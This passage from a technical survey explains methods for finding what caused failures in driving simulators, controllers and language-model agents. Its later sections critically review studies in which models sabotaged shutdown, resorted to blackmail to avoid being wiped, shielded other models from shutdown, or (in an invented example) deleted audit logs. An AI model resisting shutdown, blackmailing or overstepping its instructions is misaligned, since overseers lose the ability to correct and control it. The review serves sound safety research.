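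Yaacov and colleagues give an example from LiteRacer in which the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 form a sufficient explanation, and so do obstacles 1, 5 and 6. An engineer who knew only the first set might remove obstacle 3, but the car would still crash. Obstacles 1 and 3 form a necessary explanation. Removing both prevents the crash, although the car wouldn't crash if they were the only obstacles on the track.

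Only another run of the simulator can settle further questions, such as whether the car would still crash without obstacle 5. Obstacle 5 is in both sufficient sets, so removing it breaks both, but a third set without it might also be enough for the crash. Obstacles can also help by making the car steer away from danger.

An engineer who wants more examples of a rare failure can hold a sufficient explanation fixed and vary everything else. To prevent the failure, the engineer needs a necessary explanation.

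Necessary explanations can also be used to rank the elements. An element's degree of responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it, or zero if there is none. Obstacles 1 and 3 each have a degree of 1/2. Obstacle 6 has a degree of 1 because the car cannot hit it once it is removed. This doesn't help the engineer, so Yaacov and colleagues keep the obstacle that the car hits in place during their experiments. The degrees need not add up to 1. For example, glare and mud each have a degree of 1 in the car that fails only when both are present.

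The term "necessary explanation" suggests a stronger guarantee than the definition provides. O = 0 means only that the original failure is gone, so a set qualifies even if the car hits a different obstacle after the set is removed. The rule about types of failure is right for sufficient explanations because it excludes unrelated crashes. It is too weak for prevention, so an engineer should also require the changed run to satisfy the whole specification.

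### Searching in order of responsibility

With n observed obstacles there are 2ⁿ combinations to simulate, or 32,768 for 15 obstacles. Both papers use estimated degrees of responsibility to shorten the search:

1. Remove random combinations of observed obstacles from the original scene and run the simulator each time.
2. Keep the combinations whose removal prevented the original crash, and discard any that contain a smaller one.
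3. Give each obstacle one divided by the size of the smallest remaining combination that contains it, and sort the obstacles by this number.
4. For a sufficient explanation, put obstacles onto the empty track in this order until the original crash returns. For a necessary one, take them out of the full scene in this order until the crash disappears.
5. Search the subsets of the result for a smaller set that also works.

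For example, suppose removing obstacles A, B and C prevents the crash, and so does removing only A and B. Step 2 discards the larger combination, so A and B each get 1/2, and C gets 0 unless it appears in another combination.

Elimelech and colleagues tried the search for sufficient explanations on 32 failures, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles. The table gives the median number of simulation runs, including the random ones in step 1:

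| Obstacles | Exhaustive search | Guided, 100 samples | Guided, 200 samples | Guided, 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

With 6 obstacles, the guided search took more runs than the exhaustive search. With 15, it took about two thirds fewer, but only when the sample was large enough. With 100 samples, the ranking was so poor that step 5 alone took a median of more than 1,000 runs. The guided search always found an explanation as small as the one the exhaustive search found, usually of two or three obstacles. Leaving out step 5 reduced the number of runs to 207 for 15 obstacles and 200 samples, but the explanations then had a median of 7.5 obstacles instead of 3.

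The comparison overstates the advantage of the guided search, because the exhaustive search tries every combination even after it has found an answer. The median of 1,152 is halfway between 2⁸ and 2¹¹, so the middle two of the eight cars had observed 8 and 11 of the 15 obstacles. With 11 observed obstacles, there are 231 sets of one to three. A search that tried small sets first and stopped at the first success would find an explanation of three obstacles within 231 runs, fewer than the guided search's 399.

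Yaacov and colleagues use this stronger competitor in their study of necessary explanations. They generated 100 failures for each of 15 track configurations, 12 in LiteRacer and 3 in MetaDrive, a more realistic simulator. Each scene had 15 to 19 obstacles, and the car had observed all of them. The guided search used 50 samples. Some of the results, again in simulation runs:

| Track | 15 obstacles, exhaustive | 15 obstacles, guided | 19 obstacles, exhaustive | 19 obstacles, guided |
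|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, short and narrow, sine-shaped | 442 | 161 | 2,816 | 2,076 |
| LiteRacer, long and wide, lane shifts | 161 | 52 | 402 | 161 |
| MetaDrive, curve | 437 | 343 | 340 | 324 |
| MetaDrive, straight | 761 | 573 | 972 | 836 |
| MetaDrive, mixed | 284 | 255 | 799 | 713 |

The guided search still needed fewer runs in every configuration under the fairer test. It saved 22 to 78 percent of the runs in LiteRacer but only 5 to 28 percent in MetaDrive, which is discouraging because MetaDrive is closer to real driving.

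Yaacov and colleagues guarantee that their search returns a necessary explanation even if the estimated degrees are wrong, since in the worst case it removes everything. This assumes that clearing the track prevents the crash, which is reasonable when every obstacle can be removed. But the experiments keep the obstacle that the car hits. If the car would hit that obstacle even on an otherwise empty track, no necessary explanation exists.

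### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

Yaacov and colleagues also use necessary explanations to find counterfactual scenes in which obstacles are moved rather than removed, since a parked lorry can't be deleted from a street but could have stood a metre further left. They spend a third of the simulation runs on finding explanations. They use the rest to repeatedly pick one of these explanations at random and shift its obstacles by random amounts, leaving all other obstacles in place. The result is the closest scene found that avoids the original failure.

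They compare this with a random search that may shift any obstacle, and with DeCaF, a debugging framework that Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) present in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*. DeCaF describes each time-varying input signal by a few control points and holds the value constant between them. In the paper's main example, the engine of a car with an automatic transmission exceeds its limit of 4,750 revolutions per minute within the first 10 seconds. Seven control points describe how far the driver presses the throttle over 50 seconds, and three describe the brake.

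DeCaF first searches for inputs that violate the requirement or come close, which gives it both failing and passing tests. It then trains a model to predict from the control points whether a test will pass. Ghazal and colleagues tried four kinds of model and kept two: M5, a decision tree with a small formula at the end of each branch, and a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 trees. These models learn only which inputs tend to go with failures, although Ghazal and colleagues call them "causal models".

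For each failing test, DeCaF then proposes counterfactuals in one of three ways. Random search changes control points at random. The genetic algorithm combines and mutates a population of changed tests. It moves tests that the learned model predicts will still fail towards passing, and brings those predicted to pass closer to the original test. The third method uses a KD-tree, a data structure for finding neighbours quickly, to look up the most similar passing tests in the collection. DeCaF runs every proposal in the simulator before accepting it, so an error in the learned model can waste effort but can't make DeCaF accept a test that still fails.

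Finally, DeCaF summarises the accepted counterfactuals as a success assertion, a rule about the inputs under which the test should pass. In the transmission example the rule is:

- throttle at most 54.50 from 0 to 7.14 seconds,
- throttle at most 59.30 from 35.71 to 42.46 seconds, and
- brake at least 212.30 from 16.67 to 33.33 seconds.

An engineer can read such a rule easily, but two of its three conditions can't explain the failure, because they concern what the driver does after 16 seconds and the engine broke the limit within 10. At most, those two conditions prevent a further breach. An engineer can quickly check any explanation of a run by ruling out changes that come after the violation.

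Ghazal and colleagues tested DeCaF on the transmission, an adaptive cruise control and a simulation of five cars following one another. These systems use conventional control software instead of neural networks, though DeCaF treats any system as a black box. The KD-tree with M5 found a valid counterfactual for 82 percent of the 402 failing tests, the genetic algorithm with a random forest for 70 percent, and random search for 55 percent at best.

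The most successful combination, the KD-tree with M5, also made many unnecessary changes. Ghazal and colleagues checked for these by restoring one input signal at a time to its failing values and seeing whether the violation came back. The combination averaged 0.55 on this check, compared with 0.72 for the genetic algorithm with a random forest, and scored only 0.13 on the five cars. The nearest passing test in a collection is a different test, so it may differ from the failing one in ways that have nothing to do with the failure. Even these scores are lenient, because restoring a whole signal can't show that only one of its changed points mattered, as with the throttle in the example.

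The success assertions need similar caution. When Ghazal and colleagues generated new tests that obeyed the rules from the KD-tree with M5, 71 percent passed on average, but only 57 percent passed for the cruise control. The paper describes the conditions as "guaranteeing correct behavior", but since 43 percent of the cruise control tests failed, its rules are better treated as hints about where to look.

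DeCaF did worse in the later comparison, where Yaacov and colleagues used the version with the KD-tree and M5. In LiteRacer, their own method and random search both found a valid counterfactual every time, while DeCaF sometimes found none. MetaDrive was harder for all three. The table shows how often each succeeded there with 100 simulation runs, as a range over the five obstacle counts:

| MetaDrive track | Necessary explanations | Random search | DeCaF |
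|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 75–100% | 55–90% | 45–70% |
| Straight | 70–80% | 30–45% | 15–35% |
| Mixed | 65–90% | 50–75% | 45–65% |

One possible reason for DeCaF's weak results is its small simulation budget. In their own experiments, Ghazal and colleagues ran 30 to 50 searches per requirement, each with up to 300 simulations. From each search, DeCaF kept only the test that violated the requirement most or, if none did, came closest to violating it, so it learned from 30 to 50 tests. In the later comparison, it had a budget of 100 to 400 simulations, roughly enough for one such search.

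The perfect score of random search in LiteRacer suggests that avoiding the original crash is easy there, since almost any reshuffling of the obstacles will contain a scene that does, so the distance from the original scene is more informative. With 400 runs on the short, narrow, sine-shaped track and 19 obstacles, the average distance was 0.42 for necessary explanations, 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random search. Necessary explanations gave the closest scenes in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and obstacle count, counting only failures that all three methods solved. Finding them took about as long as random search.

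### Finding the decision that caused the failure

An engineer may want to know which of the controller's decisions led to the failure, rather than which part of the situation, such as an obstacle, did. In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024) search for such decisions in a set of recorded runs. They model the controller and its surroundings as a transition system, a set of states with rules for moving from one to the next. A state might contain the position, the velocity and the chosen action.

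They adapt the Halpern–Pearl conditions to this setting. A decision is a cause of a failure if:

- in some run, the decision occurs and the failure follows,
- in some other run, neither occurs, and
- in every run that matches the first one in the variables on the path from cause to failure, the decision again leads to the failure.

They leave out the requirement that a cause be minimal, so an answer may contain irrelevant parts.

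Checking these conditions on tens of thousands of runs is slow, and the paper's main contribution is a shortcut. The first two conditions only require that certain runs exist, so the program looks for them in a small sample of the full set. If it finds none, it enlarges the sample.

The third condition concerns all matching runs. To test it, the program merges similar states, which leaves fewer states to check but adds some runs that never took place. If the condition holds even with these extra runs, it also holds for the real ones. If it fails only because of an extra run, the program refines the merged model and tries again. Any cause found this way is also a cause in the full set of runs, but the program may miss causes and might never finish.

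The method processed 80,000 runs of a simulated lunar lander in under 250 seconds. A general-purpose SMT solver working on the full data exceeded the 1,200-second limit at 20,000 runs, and a plain search through the data exceeded it at 55,000.

More than 570 neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning, tried to set a lander down on a pad at horizontal position 0, and about 11 percent of the runs succeeded. In two of the runs, the lander drifted to position −0.32 at a height of 0.15. One controller then fired the left engine, which pushed the lander right, and it came down at −0.02. The other controller fired the main engine, and the lander came down at −0.36, off the pad. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour conclude that firing the main engine was the actual cause of the failure.

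This is plausible, but it rests on matching, as with the pairs of simulated pedestrians. Nobody intervened by changing the failing controller's one decision and letting it continue. Different networks may have flown the two runs, and their later decisions could have differed too. Even if the failing controller had fired the left engine that once, another mistake might still have made it miss the pad.

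The same problem is easier to see in the paper's example of an F-16 autopilot, which uses conventional control instead of a network. In the failing flight, the autopilot starts at 0.64 throttle, then goes to full throttle with an extreme elevator setting and reaches a forbidden angle of attack. In the successful flight, it starts at 0 throttle and continues gently. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour blame the first decision because the flights diverge there. But the more extreme second decision may have caused the violation, and comparing these two flights can't show which decision was responsible.

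With a simulator, one can return to the moment of the suspected decision, replace only that action, and let the same controller fly the rest of the run. When only logs exist, as after many accidents, matching may be the best option, but the result depends on which runs were logged. Matching can also easily miss a cause if no recorded controller took the right action in that situation.

### Agents that see a history of images

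A controller that works from images often receives several frames at once, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. A counterfactual for such a controller has to change the whole sequence consistently. For example, if it adds a car to the last frame, the earlier frames must be consistent with the car's motion.

*SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) extends the saliency-guided generator of *SAFE* to this case. The new generator takes the last four frames, a saliency map and a different action, and returns four altered frames intended to make the agent choose that action. An earlier method generated one frame and repeated it, which removed all motion from the scene. *SAFE-RL* also has the generator predict the saliency map of the altered frames, because the generator in *SAFE* tended to copy the original map. For one agent on a simulated highway, this addition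 raised the share of counterfactuals that produced the intended action from 81 to 100 percent.

Samadi and colleagues tested three agents in each of five environments. On the highway, at least 99 percent of the counterfactuals produced the intended action. At a roundabout, close to 100 percent did for two agents, but only 60 percent did for the third. In the video games Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, the success rate was 39 to 57 percent. A competing method reached 100 percent for some agents in these games, but it did so by generating the same scenes repeatedly, so success rate alone isn't enough to judge which method explains better.

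Samadi and colleagues also report that their method changes fewer pixels than competing methods in most cases. The highway counterfactuals still altered about half of all pixels, though many of these changes may be too faint to see.

In one highway example, an agent had chosen to accelerate. *SAFE-RL* surrounded its car with vehicles in every lane to make it slow down, and blocked the road ahead and the lane to the right to make it change to the left lane. Samadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's policy is rational. The result is encouraging, but as with the green traffic light, the generator may simply have learned to draw blocked lanes for these actions.

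These explanations cover only one action, while the specification applies to the whole run. Suppose the agent accelerated and hit a car two seconds later. *SAFE-RL* can show a scene in which the agent would have slowed down, but it doesn't simulate what happens next, and the toy car example shows that braking at one step may not prevent the crash. To find out whether it would, an engineer would have to recreate the altered scene in the simulator, with the vehicles at the positions and speeds that the four frames imply, and let the agent continue driving. Samadi and colleagues didn't do this. They also didn't test whether their images help people understand an agent, and relied instead on user studies of the earlier methods.

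## Explaining violations by language models and agents

In the driving simulators, the scene alone determined the run, so an engineer could change one factor, rerun the scene once and see whether the violation disappeared. One rerun is not enough for a language model, because the same prompt can lead to a violation in one run and not in the next. A language model is a network that takes a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A sampler draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

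The specification is also different, usually a rule of conduct such as "never interfere with a shutdown", and somebody has to judge whether a text breaks it. With thousands of runs, the judge is often another language model, which also makes mistakes. If the model being tested is an agent, meaning that it can run commands or send emails, the rule also covers those actions.

### Comparing violation rates

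The basic method is to edit one factor of the prompt or scenario, run both versions many times and compare how often each leads to a violation. Take an invented agent that looks after a company's files. Its instructions forbid it to delete audit logs, but it sometimes deletes them when the disk is full and the prompt mentions a deadline. With the deadline in the prompt, it deletes logs in 40 of 100 runs. Without the deadline, it does so in 10 of 100. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of

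√(0.4 × 0.6/100 + 0.1 × 0.9/100) ≈ 0.057.

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives about 11 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 19 to 41 points. Mentioning the deadline clearly raises the violation rate in this scenario. With only 10 runs of each prompt, and 4 violations with the deadline and 1 without it, the interval would run from about −6 to 66 points, so the deadline might have no effect.

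An observed violation rate of zero also has a margin of error. If an agent commits no violations in 1,000 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, or about 3,000 violations in a million runs.

Changing only one factor in a text is hard. For example, deleting a sentence about a deadline also shortens the prompt and may remove the only hint that a person is waiting for the result. An engineer can test whether these other changes matter by replacing the sentence with an irrelevant one of similar length, or by removing only the date and keeping the mention of the person.

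### Whether this run would have gone otherwise

Suppose the agent deleted the logs on a particular day, and an investigator asks whether it would have kept them without the deadline. The violation rates with and without the deadline give only a range for the probability that it would have. Assume the rates are exactly 40 and 10 percent. If the 10 runs in 100 that go wrong without the deadline are all among the 40 that go wrong with it, then 30 of the 40 violations, or 75 percent, would not have happened without the deadline. If the 10 are entirely different runs, none of the 40 violations would have happened without it. The probability is therefore between 75 and 100 percent. If removing the deadline had only lowered the rate to 30 percent, the range would be 25 to 100 percent.

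To get a single answer, one has to model the sampler's randomness. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with the Gumbel-max construction. The sampler adds a random number U(t) to the logarithm of each token's probability p(t), and picks the token for which

log p(t) + U(t)

is largest. If the U(t) are independent draws from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, each token wins with exactly its probability p(t). All the randomness is now in the U(t), which play the part of exogenous variables in a structural causal model. To compute a counterfactual, one changes the prompt or an earlier token, keeps the U(t) and computes the rest of the text again.

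Suppose the file agent's run is a single token, "delete" or "keep", with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The noise was 1.42 for "delete" and 0.31 for "keep". Adding the noise to the log-probabilities gives scores of −0.92 + 1.42 = 0.50 and −0.51 + 0.31 = −0.20, so the agent deletes the logs. Without the deadline, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, and the same noise gives scores of −0.88 and 0.20, so the agent would have kept the logs. If the noise for "delete" had been 2.92, the agent would have deleted them in both cases. Under this construction, the agent would still have deleted the logs without the deadline in a quarter of the violating runs, so the investigator's answer is 75 percent.

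Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator while the model writes, which lets them reproduce the sampling noise exactly. In one of their examples, a model writes a sad story about a Captain Lyra, and they change her name to Maeve. The new story diverges after a few words if the noise is fresh, but with the saved noise, the next sentence stays the same word for word and the one after it begins the same way. The story then diverges and ends happily, with the captain's lost love returning to her. Because the noise was the same, an engineer can tell that the name alone changed the ending, which comparing two stories with different noise could not have shown.

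*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to infer the noise from the text if nobody saved it. The method first draws a score for the token the model chose, then lower scores for all the others, and subtracts each token's log probability from its score to get the noise. Many sets of noise could have produced the same text, so the answer is again a probability. *Gumbel Machine*, a 2026 paper on rewriting student texts, uses noise recovered this way to control how closely the new text resembles the original.

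### Why the data do not settle the noise model

Another sampler could draw one number r uniformly between 0 and 1. With the deadline in the prompt, the agent deletes the logs if r is below 0.4. Without the deadline, it deletes them if r is above 0.9. The violation rates are still 40 and 10 percent, but no value of r leads to a violation in both cases. Removing the deadline would therefore have prevented 100 percent of the violations that occurred with it, instead of 75 percent.

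Rerunning the model cannot show which of the two samplers is right, because each run shows what happens under only one of the two prompts. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if a sampler adds independent noise to each token's score, the noise must follow the Gumbel distribution. They justify the assumption of independent additive noise mainly by its long use in research on how people choose. Chatzi and colleagues favor the Gumbel sampler because it is stable. For example, if the model chose "A" between two tokens with probability 0.6 and an edit raises that probability to 0.7, the counterfactual token is still "A". However, they cite later work arguing that stability is not always appropriate and sometimes permits counterfactuals it should exclude.

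The noise model is an assumption unless the deployed software used Gumbel noise and someone saved the generator's state. If it is an assumption, an incident report should give the range from 75 to 100 percent.

Keeping the noise fixed can also give misleading counterfactuals for agents that choose from numbered options. In an example from *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the noise makes the agent more likely to pick "2" again, which is now the reckless choice. Pona and colleagues instead carry over the meaning of the original choice, in this case caution, and find the options that match it in the new scene. In tests on a text game, short biographies and online comments,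 this kept the meaning more consistent than reusing token noise. But a person or another model has to select which meaning to carry over, and a different selection can change the counterfactual.

### Why models resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems, which they had to request one at a time. Partway through, the models received a message that their next request would shut the machine down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown, most notably OpenAI's o3, which sometimes did so even when instructed to allow it. This looks like self-preservation, but the models also had problems left to finish, which could explain the sabotage.

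Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 investigation by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, tried to separate the two by editing the instructions in a similar environment. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately made the request that would shut it down, in 1,000 runs of each version:

| Version | Complies |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Prompt warns of a shutdown and says to allow it | 84% |
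| Prompt says that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| No advance mention, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs of each of the last three versions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models resisted because it was unclear which instruction took priority. The last two rows are the best evidence for this, since a model acting to preserve itself should have resisted there too.

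The 7 percent compliance rate makes the original behaviour look worse than it was, because Google DeepMind counted every other action as non-compliance, including saving results or submitting answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The edit that raised compliance from 84 to 100 percent settled the order of priority, but it also told the model to keep using the request command, because in some runs the model had tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing. Some of the 16-point increase may therefore come from a clearer procedure.

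Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a 2026 paper critical of the experiment, reports that these instructions reduced shutdown avoidance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. It argues that the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This seems fair, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't include Grok 4, the model that resisted most, so whether ambiguous instructions explain its resistance remains untested.

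Some replies to Google DeepMind's post discuss what the experiment was supposed to show. One commenter argues that the model recognised that a shutdown would keep it from reaching its goal, and merely gave more weight to an explicit instruction. Developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut. The investigators answer that avoiding shutdown to finish an assigned task differs from a general drive instilled by training, and that only the first is needed to explain the results. Another commenter doubts that the warning was ambiguous, because a student told to give up their pen if someone takes it during a quiz wouldn't hide the pen. The investigators instead compare the situation to an escape room, where a player might treat an announcement that the game will end early as part of the puzzle.

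Palisade agrees that the models resisted shutdown mostly to complete the task, and says it never claimed that they had a survival drive. The remaining disagreement is about how much one learns from finding a prompt that removes the behaviour, since a long enough search will find prompts that remove or produce almost any behaviour. The experiment provides little evidence for or against self-preservation. It does show that an agent with a loosely worded task may work around a shutdown, which is a hazard whatever the motive.

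Tests from 2026 vary other parts of the situation. *ShutdownMod* (2026) sends shutdown requests to seven models during software engineering tasks. It tests whether they comply with a request, but not whether they would try to prevent one or would resist more to protect goals acquired in training. In a University of California study described by Fortune (2026), models acted to protect other models from shutdown, and did so more often when they knew other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human loyalty or avoiding harm to others. Comparing rates with and without the other models can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same increase.

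### Blackmail and the sentences that lead to it

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) introduced a scenario in which an email agent can resort to blackmail. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) adapted it. In the adapted version, the agent, Alex, learns from company emails that the technology chief, Kyle, will wipe it at 5 pm and replace it with a system that has different priorities. It also learns from other emails that Kyle is having an affair. No one who could overrule Kyle can be reached.

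Several factors could cause blackmail here: the threat of being wiped, the change of priorities, the compromising information and the lack of another way out. The prompt also includes an instruction to consider what the situation means for Alex's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Separating the effects of the first two factors requires four versions of the scenario: one with both, one with each alone and one with neither. Removing one factor at a time isn't enough because either might be sufficient by itself, as with the glare and the mud.

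A commenter on Google DeepMind's post cites the Anthropic paper as a counterexample to the claim that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance, because in the paper's variations models seem to resist shutdown even without a specific goal. This is a good reason not to extend the maths result to every case of resistance. But a scenario that states no goal can still push the model towards a goal. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, a 2026 guide, warns that conflicting directives and nudges of this kind can produce behaviour that looks interesting but is only an artefact of the set-up.

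Macar and colleagues intervene on the reasoning instead of the scenario. Many models write out a chain of thought before they act. Researchers can cut this text off at any sentence, let the model continue from there many times, and measure how often it still ends in blackmail. Macar and colleagues took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models and sampled 100 continuations for every sentence.

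A model often repeats a deleted idea a few sentences later, which would hide the effect of deleting it. The researchers resample each time the idea returns, count the attempts needed to keep it out, and compare the outcomes with and without it. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, a change in the blackmail rate from 50 to 53 percent would give about 0.002. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

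Macar and colleagues take this as a sign that self-preservation doesn't drive the blackmail, though they call it a null finding and not definitive. The main weakness is that they removed sentences about survival but left the threat itself in the prompt, where it could influence the model without the model ever mentioning it.

Another of their experiments shows how this can happen. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours it, and selected chains of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the reasoning, and let the model continue. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any single sentence. If the threat of being wiped works in the same gradual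 way, deleting the sentences about survival from the reasoning would barely change the outcome. Removing the threat from the emails would be a better test.

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, into the model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail, but sentences the model itself had generated at that point sometimes eliminated it. An engineer who edits the reasoning by hand may therefore wrongly conclude that the reasoning doesn't affect behavior. The comparison may be unfair, though, because a sentence of the model's own that expresses doubt may also contain the beginnings of a different plan.

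### When an edit changes whether the model suspects a test

In the shutdown experiment, Google DeepMind used a language model to classify Gemini's reasoning after the shutdown message. Without a warning, Gemini considered whether the message was part of the real challenge in 33 percent of the non-compliant runs. With a warning, it did so in 89 percent, though far fewer runs were non-compliant. The figures exclude compliant runs, so they can't show that suspicion caused the resistance, but they suggest that an edit can affect a model's behaviour by making the scenario look more or less like a test.

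This could explain the whole result for the file agent. Suppose the agent deletes the logs in 60 percent of the runs in which it suspects a test and in 10 percent of the others, regardless of any deadline in the prompt. If the deadline makes the scenario look so artificial that the agent suspects a test in 60 percent of runs, it deletes the logs in 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40 percent of runs. If removing the deadline also removes the suspicion, the rate falls to 10 percent. The 30-point difference is real, but it doesn't show how the agent would behave under a deadline in a setting it believes is genuine.

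Reading the chain of thought helps only if the model writes its suspicion down. Making several different edits is safer, such as adding realistic detail while keeping the deadline, or presenting the deadline in a more ordinary way. *Why did my model do that*, a guide to investigating such behaviour, found prompt and environment edits by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis. It warns, however, that it can be hard to know what an edit changes, and recommends combining methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. *Model Incrimination*, a related paper, provides six environments in which investigators can practise telling malign intent from causes such as confusion.

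### Changing the network's activations

Some researchers change the model's activations, the numbers its neurons compute while it processes a text. In activation patching, they copy some activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. For the file agent, they could copy a middle layer's activations from a run without the deadline into runs with it. If the deletion rate fell from 40 to 15 percent, that layer would carry much of the deadline's effect.

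In *Position*, a paper on causality in the study of model internals, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests to explain what such results can show. Finding that certain activations predict refusal shows only a correlation. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they have a causal effect on refusal for the tested prompts, but other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and the effect may not hold for new attempts to defeat the safeguards. A counterfactual claim is more specific, because it identifies which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which the safeguards failed. They consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

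Repeating the run with the changed activations works for a single pass through the network, and Joshi and colleagues accept the result as evidence about that pass. But a whole answer consists of many sampled tokens, so the result again depends on the noise model. It is also unclear what the patch changed. The copied activations might encode the deadline, a general sense of urgency or the length of the prompt, and the patch would lower the deletion rate in each case.

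Ravfogel and colleagues used fixed noise to measure the side effects of such interventions. They edited a model's weights to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome, then recomputed sentences unrelated to the museum. The edit was one of the most precise they tested, but it still changed these sentences by 10 to 15 percent in edit distance. Of the recomputed sentences about the Louvre, only 54.6 percent placed it in Rome. In one of them, the founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and the founder became a pope. Steering a model away from a violation may likewise change behaviour that nobody checked.

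The same caution applies to inferring motives. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) examines whether changing a small model's activations can shift its choice from KEEP to STOP in invented shutdown scenarios without disturbing its answers to other tasks. The paper notes that a preference for KEEP doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive. A shift to STOP therefore wouldn't show that such a motive had been removed.

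### Finding the failed step in an agent's trace

After an incident such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, investigators may have long records of reasoning, commands and messages. They have to find the steps worth changing before they can ask what would have happened if those steps had been different.

Simply giving the record to a language model works badly. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the best model tested, GPT-5.1, was right only 18.15 percent of the time. The paper's tool, AgentScope, first turns the record into a graph of steps, with the purpose, reasoning and action of each. It then uses a language model to check the steps against a list of rules, for instance that an action must match the reasoning before it. Finally, it selects the violation that best explains the failure, which need not be the first, because agents often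 correct early mistakes.

On 126 records from automatically generated agent systems, AgentScope and human annotators identified the same step as the cause in 25 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the set-up. On 58 records from hand-built systems, the figure was 22 to 34 percent. Human annotators can also be wrong about causes, so Bi and colleagues built a second collection by injecting errors into successful runs to make them fail. This is a better standard because the same run is known to succeed without the injected error. AgentScope's accuracy on this collection was 28 to 54 percent.

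At these rates, the step it selects is a hypothesis to test. An engineer can restore the agent's files and messages to their state just before that step, replace the step with a correct one, and run the agent from there many times. The engineer should also do many runs with the original step left in place, since the agent might recover from the error in most runs and have failed in this one by chance.

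## Checking whether a counterfactual can be relied on

### Rerunning the original system

The most basic check of a counterfactual is to replace the suspected step and run the agent again, which shows whether the change prevents the violation. The rerun has to use the original system, because many methods search on a faster, learned substitute, and a counterfactual that prevents the violation there may not do so in the original network.

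Suppose a substitute model of the toy car's network gives glare a weight of 0.9 instead of 1. It correctly predicts that the car doesn't brake in the running example (0.8 − 0.81 = −0.01), so it looks trustworthy. It also predicts that the car would have braked at a glare of 0.88 (0.8 − 0.792 = 0.008), but the real network gives −0.08, so the car still wouldn't brake. Such predictions can often be wrong, as many tests that obeyed DeCaF's learned rules still failed.

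The rerun should include every step between the sensor and the action. For example, saving a counterfactual image as an ordinary file rounds each pixel value to one of 256 levels, which can erase a small change. The changed input also has to stay inside X, and a controller has to meet the specification over the whole run.

### Comparing with real data

A counterfactual can pass the rerun and still describe a situation that never occurs. A common test for this is the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated the counterfactual is with how isolated its neighbours are. In the simplest version, the score is the counterfactual's distance to the nearest real example with the desired output, divided by that example's distance to its own nearest neighbour. If the counterfactual is 0.06 from the nearest recorded scene in which the car brakes, and that scene is 0.02 from its own nearest neighbour,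 the score is 3. Scores well above 1 indicate an outlier.

*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) reports such scores for four tabular datasets on income, reoffending and credit. ROAR, which searches for counterfactuals that remain valid after retraining, scored between 6.9 and 23.1. ST-CE, which picks its counterfactuals from real examples, scored between 1.0 and 1.3. Nearly all of ROAR's counterfactuals were still valid on retrained networks, so only testing them on retrained networks would not have revealed the problem.

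The comparison data should come from the roads where the car drives, since these may differ from the roads in the training data. It also helps to score the original scene, because failures often happen in unusual conditions, and a counterfactual close to an unusual scene will usually be unusual too. A high score isn't always a fault, as with the wet road seen through a new lens hood.

### Rival explanations

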